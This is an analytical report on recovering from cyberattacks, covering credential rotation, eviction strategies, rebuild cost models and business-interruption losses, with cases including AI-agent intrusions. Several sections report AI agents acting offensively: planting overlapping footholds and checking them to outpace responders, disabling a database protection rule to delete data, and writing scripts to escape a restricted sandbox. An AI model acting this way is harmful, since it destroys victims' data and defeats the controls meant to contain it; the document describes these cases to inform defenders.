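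Removing access in stages warns the intruder, who can use whatever access is left to create more. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation*, by Aqua Security, describes such a failure at Trivy, a free tool that checks software for known flaws. In late February 2026, an account that called itself an autonomous AI research agent broke into the automated workflows of several popular code projects, including Trivy's, according to InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026). Trivy's maintainers disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced their credentials, but some of the old ones still worked.

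Replacing the credentials took a few days. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* explains that the attacker could have used a still-valid token to copy the new secrets during that time. On 19 March, an attacker used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy and to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels of a related tool to code that steals credentials. The maintainers contained this in about three hours. Three days later, the attacker returned, published more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal code public. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that the company then locked down all automated actions, service accounts and tokens across its open-source projects.

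It's unclear whether the agent's operator was also behind the March attacks. The malware contains the name of a criminal group, TeamPCP, and Aqua considers that attribution plausible. Either way, the incomplete rotation let an attacker return, and everyone who had run the malicious versions had to rotate every secret their own build systems could reach. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* concludes that a victim should revoke all its credentials at the same time, before issuing replacements. This reverses the usual order, and everything that depends on those credentials stops working until the new ones are in place.

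CISA wrote its 2021 guidance for US agencies whose networks Russian intelligence had entered through a tampered update to SolarWinds network software. The guidance recommends the all-at-once approach on a large scale. An agency first works out what the intruder controls, then disconnects its whole network from the internet for three to five days while it resets krbtgt, removes known footholds, rebuilds machines and rotates its secrets. CISA warns that if the intruder holds administrator-level credentials, fixing individual accounts and servers will probably not remove the intruder.

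In the invented wholesaler example, three extra days offline would cost $150,000. Suppose a failed eviction means repeating $400,000 of work. Going offline is then worth the money only if it lowers the chance of failure by more than 37.5 percentage points. It could easily do so if the intruder controls the central directory, but probably wouldn't if the intruder has one stolen password to the web shop. If the attack has already closed the company, a simultaneous eviction adds few lost days and is much easier to justify.

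Preparing quietly leaves the intruder inside for longer. If spies have been reading an agency's email for six months, another week may make little difference. Waiting a week is much riskier when an AI agent could take over a company's cloud accounts in an afternoon. Responders can partly avoid choosing between preparation and speed by disconnecting the affected systems from the network immediately, then replacing the credentials while the systems are isolated. This works less well for cloud services and suppliers' systems, which the intruder may be able to reach from anywhere.

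### The Unit 42 ten-hour intrusion

Responders may have very little time. Cruz, Bareil and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, describe an intrusion in which a human attacker directed several AI agents through a company's network in under ten hours. They estimate that a human team would have needed about two weeks. The authors work for Unit 42, the investigation arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which responded to the attack.

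The attacker got in through a public web service, and an agent mapped the company's internal systems. Other agents searched the company's code for passwords and tokens that programmers had left there. Some of those tokens gave access to the secrets manager, which held the master administrative credentials. The attacker then took cloud access keys from the company's automated build system and used them to run AI models at the company's expense. The attacker did not need a previously unknown software flaw for any of these steps.

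Unit 42 first called this intrusion a ransomware attack, then corrected the description a day later. The attacker demanded a ransom, but the published account contains no mention of encryption. The attacked company therefore probably had to replace credentials and remove the attacker's hidden access without also having to restore encrypted data, which is a large job.

The evidence for how much the agents did is weaker than the headline suggests. Cornelißen (2026) objects in *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day* that the attribution to AI comes from what the extortionist said during negotiations. That goes a little too far, because the investigators also found parallel calls to several AI models, structured files for passing information between agents, and scripts they judged to be AI-generated. These traces show that the attacker used AI, but not how much of the work it did. The two-week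 comparison is also Unit 42's own estimate, and nobody timed a human team on the same network.

The agents left overlapping footholds of five kinds:

- SSH keys, which allow remote login to a server
- serverless functions, small programs that run in the cloud provider's account
- container restart policies, settings that bring packaged software back after it stops
- cloud identities, which are accounts with the cloud provider
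- automated build pipelines, which assemble and install the company's software

Unit 42 points out that agents make it easier to maintain and test all of these footholds in parallel. A human intruder could set up the same ones, but would have to spend time checking that each still worked. An agent that checks them every few minutes could notice the first removal and start adding replacements before the responders get to the second, which is a strong reason to remove them all at once. Unit 42 recommends prepared scripts that simultaneously cancel credentials, end sessions, freeze build pipelines and isolate cloud accounts, though it also sells products for this kind of defence. A false alarm that set off such a script would cause a serious outage.

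The attacker tried to put a backdoor into the company's Terraform files, the definitions used to build its cloud systems. Branch protection, a setting that blocks changes to important code unless they meet fixed rules such as approval by a second person, stopped the attempt. Cornelißen notes that this was the only defence shown to have held. It probably helped the recovery too, because if the backdoor had entered those files unnoticed, the company could have reinstalled it every time it rebuilt its systems.

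Unit 42 did not publish a list of what the victim revoked or the cost of its recovery. Judging from the attack, the victim would have had to revoke the tokens and passwords in the code, everything in the secrets manager, the master credentials, the cloud keys, and any SSH keys and identities the agents had added. For a large company, that could easily be thousands of credentials.

### The chance of finding every foothold

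More footholds make an eviction less likely to succeed, even if the responders are very good at finding them. Suppose they find each foothold with probability p, and finding one has no effect on their chance of finding another. With n footholds,

chance of finding them all = pⁿ

| Footholds | Chance of finding all, if p = 0.95 | Chance of missing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
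| 20 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

The responders would need about a 99.7 percent chance of finding each foothold to have a 95 percent chance of finding all 20. If the wholesaler has to repeat $400,000 of work if they miss any, the expected cost of failure is about $90,000 with five footholds and $257,000 with 20. These figures assume that the intruder always comes back, which an extortionist might not bother to do. But Fidelis Security reports that in July 2026 Sysdig caught the operator of an earlier agent attack returning to the same compromised machine with ransomware designed to destroy AI models.

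In practice, finding one foothold often depends on finding another. If a script created 20 accounts with similar names in the same minute, a responder who finds one will probably find the rest. In an extreme case, responders have a 95 percent chance of recovering the agent's notes, which list every foothold, and find nothing without them. Each foothold still has a 95 percent chance of discovery, but responders now have a 95 percent chance of finding all 20, compared with 36 percent if the discoveries were independent, and a 5 percent chance of finding none.

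An intruder can counter this by using different kinds of foothold. The people who check servers for unfamiliar SSH keys may not be the people who review cloud functions, and they use different logs. Finding one foothold is then weaker evidence that the responders will find the others, so the real chance of finding them all moves back towards the figure that assumes independence. Responders are also better at finding some kinds of foothold than others. If they find four footholds with probability 0.99 each and an obscure container setting with probability 0.70, their chance of finding all five is 0.67. Practice at finding new administrator accounts won't help much if they usually fail because they miss the container setting.

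A full rebuild avoids most of this problem because it removes hidden access, such as a key left on a server, even if the responders never found it. CISA says a full rebuild is often the safest action when a very capable intruder has taken over the systems that manage identity.

Rebuilding machines still leaves the footholds that aren't on them. In the Unit 42 case, new servers would not have removed the rogue cloud identities or functions, which belong to the cloud account. The victim also has to make sure it doesn't restore a foothold from a backup. If responders find each foothold with probability 0.95, their chance of removing all 20 is 0.36. If a rebuild destroys 17 of them, the chance of removing the rest rises to 0.86.

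### When stolen tokens reach hundreds of companies

Credentials stolen from one company can create work for many others. In August 2025, attackers stole tokens from Drift, a website chatbot made by the software company Salesloft. Businesses had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, where they keep customer records, so the tokens let the attackers read those records. Google said it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, according to CyberScoop. Google's investigators didn't attribute the thefts to AI agents, but victims of the ShinyHunters affiliate's agents faced much the same kind of clean-up.

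The attackers had access to Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub between March and June, according to The Hacker News (2025). They copied customers' data between 8 and 18 August. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. By then, the attackers were already searching the stolen records for passwords and cloud keys, which cancelling Drift's tokens did not disable. On 28 August, Google widened its advice and told Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to the product as potentially compromised.

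Cloudflare was one of the affected customers. The attackers copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes on 17 August, and it learned of the problem on 23 August. It disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce account, issued new secrets, and reconnected the services one by one (Cloudflare, 2025). It also wrote tools to search the stolen text for anything that looked like a credential, and found 104 of its own access tokens, which customers had apparently pasted into requests for help. Cloudflare rotated them all, though it had seen no suspicious use of them, and notified its own affected customers on 2 September.

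Cloudflare told its customers ten days after the first notice. Salesforce restored its connection with Salesloft on 7 September, according to SecurityWeek, 18 days after the tokens were cancelled. Cloudflare's token count and dates don't show how many people worked on the response. But if each of 700 organisations spent only 50 staff hours checking its records and replacing secrets, the total would be 35,000 hours, almost none of which would appear in Salesloft's own remediation costs.

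### Staff hours per thousand credentials

None of these companies published how many staff hours its rotation took, so any estimate rests largely on assumptions. One starting point is Cloudflare's failed rotation in March 2025, in which engineers took 48 minutes from creating the new credentials to deleting the old ones. Cloudflare normally expects at least two people to check such a change. If two people worked the whole time, that's 1.6 staff hours for a routine rotation in which the system using the credentials was already known.

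The other figures in this estimate are invented. The estimate covers 1,000 exposed credentials at a company that does most of the work by hand, and it assumes that 2 percent of rotations, excluding those of staff passwords, break something.

| Work | Number | Staff hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff passwords | 600 | 5 minutes | 50 |
| Service credentials, dependents known | 300 | 1.6 | 480 |
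| Service accounts, dependents unknown | 90 | 6 | 540 |
| Signing keys and master credentials | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Repairing what the rotation broke | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| Total | | | 1,350 |

At $100 an hour, the work costs $135,000, and ten people would need a little over three weeks. The mix of credentials matters much more than their number. Resetting a thousand staff passwords would take only about 83 hours, while replacing the credentials of a thousand service accounts with unknown dependents would take 6,000 hours before any repairs. A company that already rotates its service credentials automatically would need far less time, unless the intruder had taken over the rotation system.

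At 1.6 hours each, replacing Cloudflare's 5,000 production credentials in 2023 would have taken 8,000 hours, or about 36 people working full time from 27 November to 5 January. That is plausible for a project that occupied a large part of Cloudflare's technical staff, but it is a weak check on the 1.6-hour figure because those staff were also doing much else.

The wholesaler might have 300 staff passwords, 30 service credentials with known dependents, nine without known dependents, and one signing key. On the same assumptions, replacing them would take about 155 hours and cost about $15,500, which is small compared with a $500,000 recovery. But its two IT staff would need nearly two weeks to do the work alone, and the company loses $50,000 each day it stays closed. It should therefore pay for extra people, even at several times the usual rate, and start with the credentials the warehouse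 and the web shop need to reopen.

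## Rebuilding systems and restoring data

A new password gives little protection if someone types it into a machine the intruder still controls. The company therefore has to decide whether to inspect, reinstall or replace each affected machine. It also has to restore its data, which is a separate job. A rebuilt warehouse server, for example, needs both the stock records and software that can read them before it is useful again.

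### The order of work

The responders start by building a clean environment, a separate network that no machine on the old one can reach. They use new or wiped equipment, or a new cloud account, and administrators work on it only from laptops with newly installed operating systems. Otherwise, the intruder could watch the rebuild and tamper with each machine as it was added.

Identity systems come next. The plumbing wholesaler would rebuild its central directory before its warehouse system, because anyone who still controlled the old directory could log straight in to the rebuilt warehouse system.

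The responders then add the core services that other machines need, such as the one that translates machine names into network addresses. They also set up monitoring at this stage, to record what each rebuilt machine does from the start.

Applications and their data come next, roughly in order of how much the business loses without them, though dependencies often change this order. The wholesaler wants its web shop back first, but the shop takes its stock figures from the warehouse system, so the responders have to restore the warehouse system first. For each application, they install the software from a clean image, apply any missing updates and load the data. Then somebody who uses the application every day should try it. A warehouse manager will notice a stock count of minus forty boilers that an incident responder might miss.

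Before reconnecting a machine, the responders check that the flaw the intruder used is closed and that the old credentials no longer work. They also compare the machine's accounts and scheduled tasks with a list of what should be there. It's best to reconnect machines in small groups and wait a while between groups, so that if a foothold has survived, the responders can discover it while only a few machines are online.

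### Clean images and backups

A company needs some reason to believe that its images are clean. The safest source is the software maker's original installation files. The company can also calculate a digital fingerprint of each image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and keep the fingerprints where an intruder can't reach them. An image saved last month may be compromised if the intruder arrived two months ago. Even a clean image may contain the flaw that let the intruder in, so the responders have to update it before they connect the machine.

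Backups have to be recent as well as clean, and intruders look for them. Clark found that in the first of the two JADEPUFFER operations, the agent logged in to a file store with the store's default password and listed its contents, which included backups. Backups offer little protection against an intruder who can delete them with a stolen administrator password.

One remedy is an offline backup, such as a disk kept unplugged when not in use. Another is immutable storage, which prevents anyone, even an administrator, from changing or deleting a file before a set date. Copies on the affected machine offer much weaker protection. Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that the ransomware in the second JADEPUFFER operation contains code to delete the snapshots that Windows keeps on its own disks. In the first operation, the agent deleted a program's current settings and its built-in history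 of earlier ones.

Restoring a backup can restore an intruder's access, even if nobody has altered the backup. If the intruder plants a scheduled task before the backup runs, restoring the machine from that backup also restores the task. The JADEPUFFER agent planted such a task, which contacted the attacker's server every 30 minutes. Responders usually avoid this problem by reinstalling the programs from a clean image and restoring only the data.

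Data can also contain footholds. The same agent added a new administrator called "xadmin" directly to a database's table of users. Restoring this database from a backup made after that would bring the account back, even on a newly installed server. Responders therefore have to search restored data for anything that grants access or runs as code.

They also have to choose which backup to use. Suppose the wholesaler's responders find that the intruder first logged in on the Wednesday before the alert. Tuesday's backup is safe, but restoring it would lose five days of orders. Two clerks needed a week to re-enter Sunday's orders, so five days' worth would take them at least five weeks. It is probably cheaper to restore Saturday's orders and stock records onto clean software and pay someone to check them. A fast intrusion makes the choice easier, because if the whole attack takes ten hours, the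 previous night's backup probably predates it.

### Inspecting or rebuilding

Responders can inspect a suspect system and return it to use if they find nothing, or they can rebuild it without looking further. Inspection is usually cheaper, but it can miss a foothold. Let I be the cost of inspecting, R the cost of rebuilding and L the loss if a foothold survives. Let q be the chance that the system contains a foothold and the inspection misses it. On average,

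cost of inspecting = I + q·L

cost of rebuilding = R

so rebuilding is cheaper when

q > (R − I) / L

A company with 50 suspect servers might spend $50,000 to inspect them all or $200,000 to rebuild them. If missing a foothold would cost $10 million, the extra $150,000 for rebuilding is 1.5 percent of that loss. Rebuilding therefore has the lower expected cost when the chance that inspection misses a foothold is above 1.5 percent.

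The chance of a miss, q, is the chance that the intruder left a foothold on these servers multiplied by the chance that inspection fails to find it. If the first chance is 20 percent and inspection misses one foothold in ten, q is 2 percent and the company should rebuild. If good logs reduce the first chance to 5 percent, q falls to 0.5 percent and inspection is the better choice. A careful investigation can therefore save the company the cost of a rebuild.

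The threshold moves a lot when the inputs change. Each row below makes one change to the example.

| Change to the example | Rebuilding pays when q exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5% |
| Automation cuts the cost of rebuilding to $60,000 | 0.1% |
| Rebuilding keeps the company closed three days longer, at $50,000 a day | 3% |
| Inspection has a 50% chance of finding tampering that forces a rebuild anyway | 0.5% |
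| The rebuild has a 1% chance of bringing a foothold back | 2.5% |
| A missed foothold costs $500,000 | 30% |

A company that inspects a system and then has to rebuild it pays for both, which is easy to overlook. Inspecting therefore makes little sense when the responders already expect to find something.

The last row is closer to the wholesaler's situation. If missing a foothold means repeating a $500,000 recovery, inspection can be worth choosing even when it is fairly unreliable. Hugging Face, by contrast, rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. It could replace cloud machines cheaply, and an intruder left inside might have tampered with software that many other companies download.

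A company can also apply the rule to one server at a time. In the example, rebuilding a single server costs $3,000 more than inspecting it, and a foothold there could still lead to the full $10 million loss. Rebuilding is therefore worth the extra cost if the chance of a foothold remaining after inspection is above 0.03 percent, or about one in 3,300. Inspection is unlikely to get the chance that low on a server where the intruder ran commands, but it might on a server that complete network logs show the intruder never reached. So the company might rebuild 30 servers and inspect 20.

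This server-by-server version assumes responders have removed the intruder everywhere else. If there is a 40 percent chance that a foothold survives on another machine, rebuilding this server is worth about 40 percent less, because the loss may happen anyway.

The loss from a missed foothold is the hardest number to estimate, because the intruder might never come back or might do only minor damage. If the company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a surviving foothold leads to the $10 million loss, it should use $5 million in the formula, which doubles the threshold to 3 percent.

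### The two JADEPUFFER operations

Sysdig, which reported both attacks in July 2026, calls the operator behind them JADEPUFFER. In the first attack, the agent entered through Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, using a flaw that Langflow's developers had fixed more than a year earlier. It then attacked a separate server running a database and Nacos, a service that supplies other programs with their settings.

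After encrypting the 1,342 Nacos configuration records, the agent deleted whole databases. When one deletion failed because other data depended on that database, the agent turned off the rule protecting such links and tried again.

Paying the ransom would not have restored the records, because the agent never kept the encryption key. The money might not have reached the attacker either. Clark noticed that the Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's technical documentation, though it also belongs to a live wallet. The model may have reproduced the address from its training data, or the operator may control the wallet. According to *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, blames an unskilled human operator for not making sure that the agent stored the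 keys.

The database server's log may have been the one place to recover the key. In the code Clark published, the agent sends the key to the server as part of the encryption command, so a server that logged the full text of every command would have recorded it. Responders could then have recovered the key if they had preserved the log. Many servers don't keep such a log, and the key would not have brought back the deleted databases, for which the victim would have needed a backup.

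In the second operation, the agent returned to the same Langflow machine and tried to install ransomware called ENCFORGE. It targets about 180 types of file, including trained AI models, the datasets used to train them and the indexes that AI applications search. ENCFORGE uses a second key to lock its encryption key in a way that only the operator can undo, so this time the operator could in principle have sold the victim a way to recover its files.

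Sysdig estimates that recreating a specialised business AI model would cost $75,000 to $500,000, including several training runs on rented processors and the engineers' time. The estimate is per model, so a company that loses ten models on one shared disk could pay $750,000 to $5 million. If the attack also destroys the training data, the company has to reconstruct it before it can start training.

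The estimate is plausible for a company with no usable backup, but Sysdig goes too far when it says that models "cannot be restored". A finished model is a set of files that a company can copy like any others, and Sysdig itself recommends keeping offline or immutable snapshots of them. A company with a good snapshot only has to repeat the training it did after taking the snapshot, and for a finished model there may be none. Sysdig sells security software for cloud systems and mentions its own product in the report. It also doesn't show how it calculated its range, so the figures are best treated as a rough guide.

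It is unclear how much harm either operation did to a real business. The Langflow machine was probably a decoy, a computer that researchers leave exposed to record attacks on it. Sysdig never says so, but Clark describes a stolen file as landing "inside the jail", meaning an isolated area, and says the agent read text that someone "planted" there. The machine also remained open to the same flaw after Sysdig published its first report, and Sysdig would presumably have warned a real owner to fix it.

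The database server in the first operation may well have belonged to a real business. Clark calls it the victim's production server, and the agent's corrections suggest a working database was responding to its commands. But Sysdig reconstructed the damage from commands it captured on the Langflow machine, and it did not name the victim or describe a recovery. Brandefense's *Agentic Ransomware* (2026) notes that no government agency or other independent authority has confirmed the attack. ManageEngine adds that Sysdig hasn't disclosed how many victims there were.

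There is no evidence that the agent destroyed any models in the second operation. Its attempt to download ENCFORGE failed. Sysdig's researchers later found the program on the attacker's server under a name beginning with a dot, while the name the agent had requested returned an error. The agent spent the next five and a half minutes writing six scripts to break out of its restricted part of the machine. The last script was meant to copy ENCFORGE across, run it and count the encrypted files, but Clark reports no count, and the program may never have arrived. Mascellino (2026) wrote in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* that ENCFORGE "swept every model variant on shared storage", but Sysdig's report supports only the claim that it could.

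The two operations therefore show what an agent will try to destroy and which backups would survive, but they provide no figures for the actual cost of recovery.

### Maersk and the British Library

Better records of what a full rebuild involves come from two attacks that did not involve AI agents. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but mainly destroyed data, spread through the Danish shipping company Maersk. According to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*, its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said the company had to install 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications, and did so in ten days. Snabe said such a job would normally take at least six months, CIO Dive reported.

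Other accounts give different durations. *World's Biggest Shipper Back Online After Massive Cyberattack* (Smith, 2017) reported Maersk's announcement that it could reopen its key applications less than a week after the attack. Deloitte, a consultancy that had more than 130 people working on the recovery, says in *Delivering sustainable transformation* that rebuilding all of Maersk's technology took five weeks. These figures are compatible if they refer to different stages, with the most important applications coming back first, most of the machines following within ten days, and the remaining work taking several more weeks.

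Maersk put its losses at $200 million to $300 million in its second-quarter report and attributed them to "significant business interruption", according to Security Affairs. Much of that was lost business, so dividing $250 million by the 49,000 servers and PCs, which gives about $5,100 per machine, is a bad way to estimate the cost of a rebuild. A crude estimate of the labour cost is much lower. If 130 consultants each worked 40 hours a week for five weeks, at an assumed $300 an hour, their 26,000 hours cost $7.8 million, or about 3 percent of the loss. This leaves out Maersk's own staff, any new equipment and the longer hours people work in a crisis, but even several times that amount would be a small part of $250 million.

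In October 2023, a ransomware group called Rhysida attacked the British Library. The group copied about 600 gigabytes of data and encrypted or destroyed servers, and the library's services were still disrupted four months later, according to DLTJ's *Learnings from the British Library Cybersecurity Report*, a summary of the library's own review. In January 2024, the estimated cost of recovering the library's IT systems was up to £7 million, according to Computer Weekly's *British Library opens up over ransomware attack to help others*.

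The main cause of the delay was old technology. The British Library could not restore many of the systems it depended on in their original form, so it had to rebuild or replace them. Databarracks' *Anatomy of a Crisis* (2026) describes this as a multi-year programme that cost more than ten times the ransom demand. Databarracks sells recovery services, but the library's own *Cyber-attack recovery update* also suggests a very long recovery. This undated page, written after the chief executive at the time of the attack had left, says that the library is still restoring services.

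The number of machines is therefore a poor guide to how long a rebuild will take. Maersk had tens of thousands of PCs, but office PCs are much alike, so a team that has worked out how to reinstall one can repeat the process. The library had to find a separate solution for each old system. Some of its spending bought better technology than it had before, which makes the cost of the attack itself hard to isolate. Insurers often refuse to pay for such improvements.

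### Cloud machines and old machines

A company can rebuild fastest when it has defined its systems in code. Many cloud users keep files that list every machine, the image it runs and the connections it may make, and a program creates the machines from these files. Creating fifty machines this way takes little longer than creating one, and the company can keep the old ones switched off as evidence. The responders spend most of their time checking that the definitions are clean and replacing the credentials that the new machines will use.

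The definitions then become a target. In the ten-hour intrusion that Unit 42 investigated, the attacker tried to plant a backdoor in them. The JADEPUFFER agent searched early on for the records that Terraform, a widely used program of this kind, keeps of the systems it has created. These records can contain passwords. A company that relies on automated rebuilding should keep a copy of its definitions that nobody can change from the live systems, or it may have nothing trustworthy to rebuild from.

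Rebuilding physical machines requires people on site. If each of Maersk's 45,000 PCs took 20 minutes of somebody's attention, the total would be 15,000 hours, or about 125 people working twelve-hour days for ten days. Those people would also have to be in the right places, and Maersk had offices, ports and ships in more than 120 countries. Companies that need new hardware also have to wait for delivery.

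Old software can be harder to replace than old hardware. Suppose the wholesaler can recreate its cloud-based web shop in an afternoon, but its warehouse system runs on a server in a back room. The firm that wrote the warehouse software closed in 2016, and nobody can find the installation disc. The responders could try to extract the program from a backup and run it on a new server, but they couldn't be certain that the backup was free of tampering. Otherwise, the company has to buy a new warehouse system and move fifteen years of records into it, which could take months. Carefully inspecting the old server and keeping it may be the only way to reopen within a week, even if the responders would much rather rebuild. They could reduce the risk of keeping it by cutting it off from everything except the web shop and watching its traffic closely.

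### How rebuilds fail

Configuration settings are easy to forget when making backups because they are small. The records that the JADEPUFFER agent encrypted were settings, such as where to find a database and how to log in to it. A company that lost such settings could reinstall every program that used them and restore all its customer data, and still find that none of those programs worked. Staff would then have to reconstruct the settings from old emails, program code and memory. Settings take up almost no space, so there is little reason to leave them out of the offline backup.

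Many companies find out whether their backups work only when they need them. A backup job may have skipped the main database every night for two years because the file was in use. Or the backup may be complete but slow to restore. Copying 20 terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 44 hours at full speed, and the company may have planned for an afternoon. A trial restoration would reveal either problem. A trial that takes two people a day, at $100 an hour each, costs $1,600. The wholesaler loses $50,000 for each day it stays closed, so the trial is worth paying for if it has more than a 3.2 percent chance of shortening a closure by a day.

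Dependencies can also form a circle. The wholesaler's backup software might rely on the central directory to approve every login, while the only good copy of the directory is in the backup. Nobody notices this while both systems are running. To break the circle, the company needs an emergency account that works without the directory, with its password on paper in a safe. A complete shutdown and restart would expose most such circles in advance, but few companies want to do one.

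Reinfection can waste the whole rebuild. JADEPUFFER's second operation used the same flaw in the same machine as the first. If a real company had restored that machine from a clean backup without updating Langflow, the agent could have got back in with the same request. An infected machine that the responders missed can also reinfect clean ones. At the wholesaler, this might be the laptop of a salesman who was on holiday during the recovery and connects it to the office network when he returns. The company should therefore block every device from the network until someone has inspected or rebuilt it, even if some staff complain.

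## Counting downtime and lost business

While the responders rebuild, the company loses sales. That loss can only be estimated, because it depends on what customers would have bought if the attack hadn't happened.

### How to measure business interruption

Accountants compare the period of disruption with an imaginary version of the same period without an attack:

business interruption = expected income − actual income − costs saved + extra expense

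Expected income is what customers would have paid the company in a normal period. Costs saved are those that stop when trade stops, such as buying stock. Extra expense is what the company spends to keep trading or to reopen sooner, such as overtime and hired vans.

On a normal day, the plumbing wholesaler takes in $200,000 from customers and spends $150,000 on stock, fuel and other costs that depend on sales. If it closes for a day, it loses the $200,000 but saves the $150,000, so its loss is $50,000. It still has to pay wages and rent, so they don't reduce the loss. Counting only the missing sales would give four times the true figure.

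Most of the arguments are about expected income. Last year's sales are the obvious guide, but the company may have since opened a branch or lost its biggest customer. In an insurance claim, the company has reason to stress the new branch and the insurer the lost customer.

### Recovery curves

Companies usually return to normal trade gradually. The wholesaler might spend a week taking orders by phone, then reopen the web shop with unreliable stock figures. Later it would be busier than usual for a while, as customers who had waited placed their orders. A recovery curve shows a company's trade each day as a share of its normal level.

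| Stage | Working days | Share of normal trade | Full days lost | Loss at $50,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 6 | 0% | 6 | $300,000 |
| Phone orders only | 5 | 40% | 3 | $150,000 |
| Web shop open, stock figures unreliable | 10 | 80% | 2 | $100,000 |
| Clearing the backlog | 10 | 110% | −1 | −$50,000 |
| Total | 31 | | 10 | $500,000 |

The interruption costs $540,000, including $40,000 of overtime, whereas counting only the six closed days gives $300,000. In the earlier formula for the total cost, t should therefore be the number of full days' trade lost, which is ten here. Using ten days and adding the overtime raises the wholesaler's total recovery cost from $500,000 to $740,000.

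In symbols, if c is the share of normal trade on a given day and b is the loss on a day of complete closure,

business interruption = b × (sum of 1 − c over all the days) + extra expense

Counting a half-open day as half a day's loss is only roughly right. The loss can be smaller if the company reopens its most profitable work first, or larger if staff need twice as long to handle each order by hand. How many of the lost sales the company makes up later depends on what it sells. A builder fitting out new flats may wait a fortnight for radiators, but a plumber with a burst pipe will go to another shop.

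### Jaguar Land Rover

After the attack in late August 2025, Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) shut down all its systems worldwide and stopped making cars. It restored some of the systems that bring in cash before it restarted its factories. By 25 September, it had increased its capacity to process invoices and was reopening the warehouse that distributes spare parts (JLR, *Statement on Cyber Incident*, 2025). In early October, JLR (2025) announced that its Wolverhampton engine plant would restart the next day and that the car plants at Solihull and at Nitra in Slovakia would follow shortly. Production was back to normal by mid-November, according to JLR (2026). The factories had stood idle for about five weeks and worked below their normal rate for about five more.

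JLR recorded £196 million of attack costs for July to September and another £64 million for October to December, for a total of £260 million, not counting lost profit. JLR (2026) gave no full-year figure for these costs in its annual results in May.

The estimate of lost profit depends heavily on which quarter is treated as normal. JLR (2025) reported a loss of £485 million before tax and exceptional items (one-off costs that companies list separately) for July to September 2025. The table compares that loss with results for three other quarters, taken from JLR, including figures it published in August (JLR, 2026), and from Makhana Mornings' *JLR’s profit recovery still has a cash-flow test to pass* (2026).

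| Quarter taken as normal | Profit before tax and exceptional items | Implied shortfall in July–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | £398m | £883m |
| April–June 2025 | £351m | £836m |
| July–September 2026 | £6m | £491m |

The quarter just before the attack is probably the best baseline, because JLR was already facing higher US tariffs and winding down its old Jaguar models, but some of the £836 million may still have been unrelated to the attack. Comparisons over longer periods are less reliable. JLR's annual profit on the same measure fell from £2.5 billion to £14 million, and the company blamed tariffs, the Chinese market and the Jaguar changeover as well as the stoppage.

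The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025) avoided this problem by modelling lost production directly. It estimated that JLR's UK factories lost production of close to 5,000 cars a week while they were closed, at a cost of £108 million a week in fixed costs and lost profit. It then assumed a straight-line recovery from 8 October to early January.

At that rate, the five closed weeks cost £540 million. A recovery lasting until early January would add about £690 million, but one that ended in mid-November would add only about £290 million. The earlier recovery therefore reduces the modelled loss at JLR's UK factories from roughly £1.2 billion to £830 million, before counting any production made up later. The centre used the same production assumptions for suppliers, so its £1.9 billion national total is probably also too high, if its other assumptions were right. In December 2026, *JLR's Smyth reflects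 on last year's cyber crisis* (O'Hanlon, 2026) still described a £2 billion crisis.

Up to half of the national total fell on other businesses, mainly JLR's nearly one thousand direct suppliers and the thousands of firms that supply them. Some cut pay or laid off staff, and at least one took out a personally guaranteed loan to keep going. JLR introduced a £500 million scheme that paid qualifying suppliers when it scheduled production. This eased their cash shortage but didn't replace their lost orders.

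The British state guaranteed a £1.5 billion commercial loan to JLR, but the company hadn't drawn on it by the end of March 2026, so taxpayers had not had to pay out on the guarantee. The cost to the public was indirect. ComplexDiscovery reports that the Bank of England named the disruption as one reason why UK growth in the third quarter of 2025 was slightly weaker than expected. The government also presumably lost tax on profits that JLR and its suppliers didn't make.

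### Marks & Spencer

Marks & Spencer, a British food and clothing retailer, was attacked in April 2025. It suspended online clothing orders for seven weeks, according to Retail Gazette's *Marks & Spencer expects return to profit growth after cyber attack* (2026), but kept selling in its shops. Marks & Spencer's *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) gives enough detail to plot an actual recovery curve. The figures below compare each quarter's sales with a year earlier.

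| Sales | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing and home, online | −58.5% | −29.7% | +1.0% | +6.1% |
| Clothing and home, in shops | −3.5% | −3.2% | −4.4% | +3.3% |
| Food | +7.1% | +8.5% | +5.5% | +7.1% |

The drops in online sales over the first two quarters add up to 88 percent of a normal quarter's online sales, assuming the two quarters are usually about the same size. That is more than eleven weeks of online sales lost from a seven-week suspension.

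Profit took longer to recover than sales. In the second half of the year, clothing and home sales were slightly higher than a year earlier, but the company was still selling off excess seasonal stock at reduced prices. A dress meant for May that sells at half price in the autumn still counts as a sale, but most of the profit is lost. A claim that covered losses only until the website reopened would have left out this lost profit.

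Over the year, operating profit fell by £265 million in clothing and home and by £47 million in food, a combined £312 million. Interactive investor's *M&S follows hack with strongest finances in years* mentions that the company had forecast a similar hit of £300 million. The attack did not cause the whole fall, because wages and payroll taxes also rose and the food business paid a new £24.5 million packaging charge. On the other hand, food sales were growing by 7 percent, so the food business might have expected its profit to rise, and last year's profit may be too low a baseline. The company also saved some money by moving fewer goods and setting aside less for staff bonuses.

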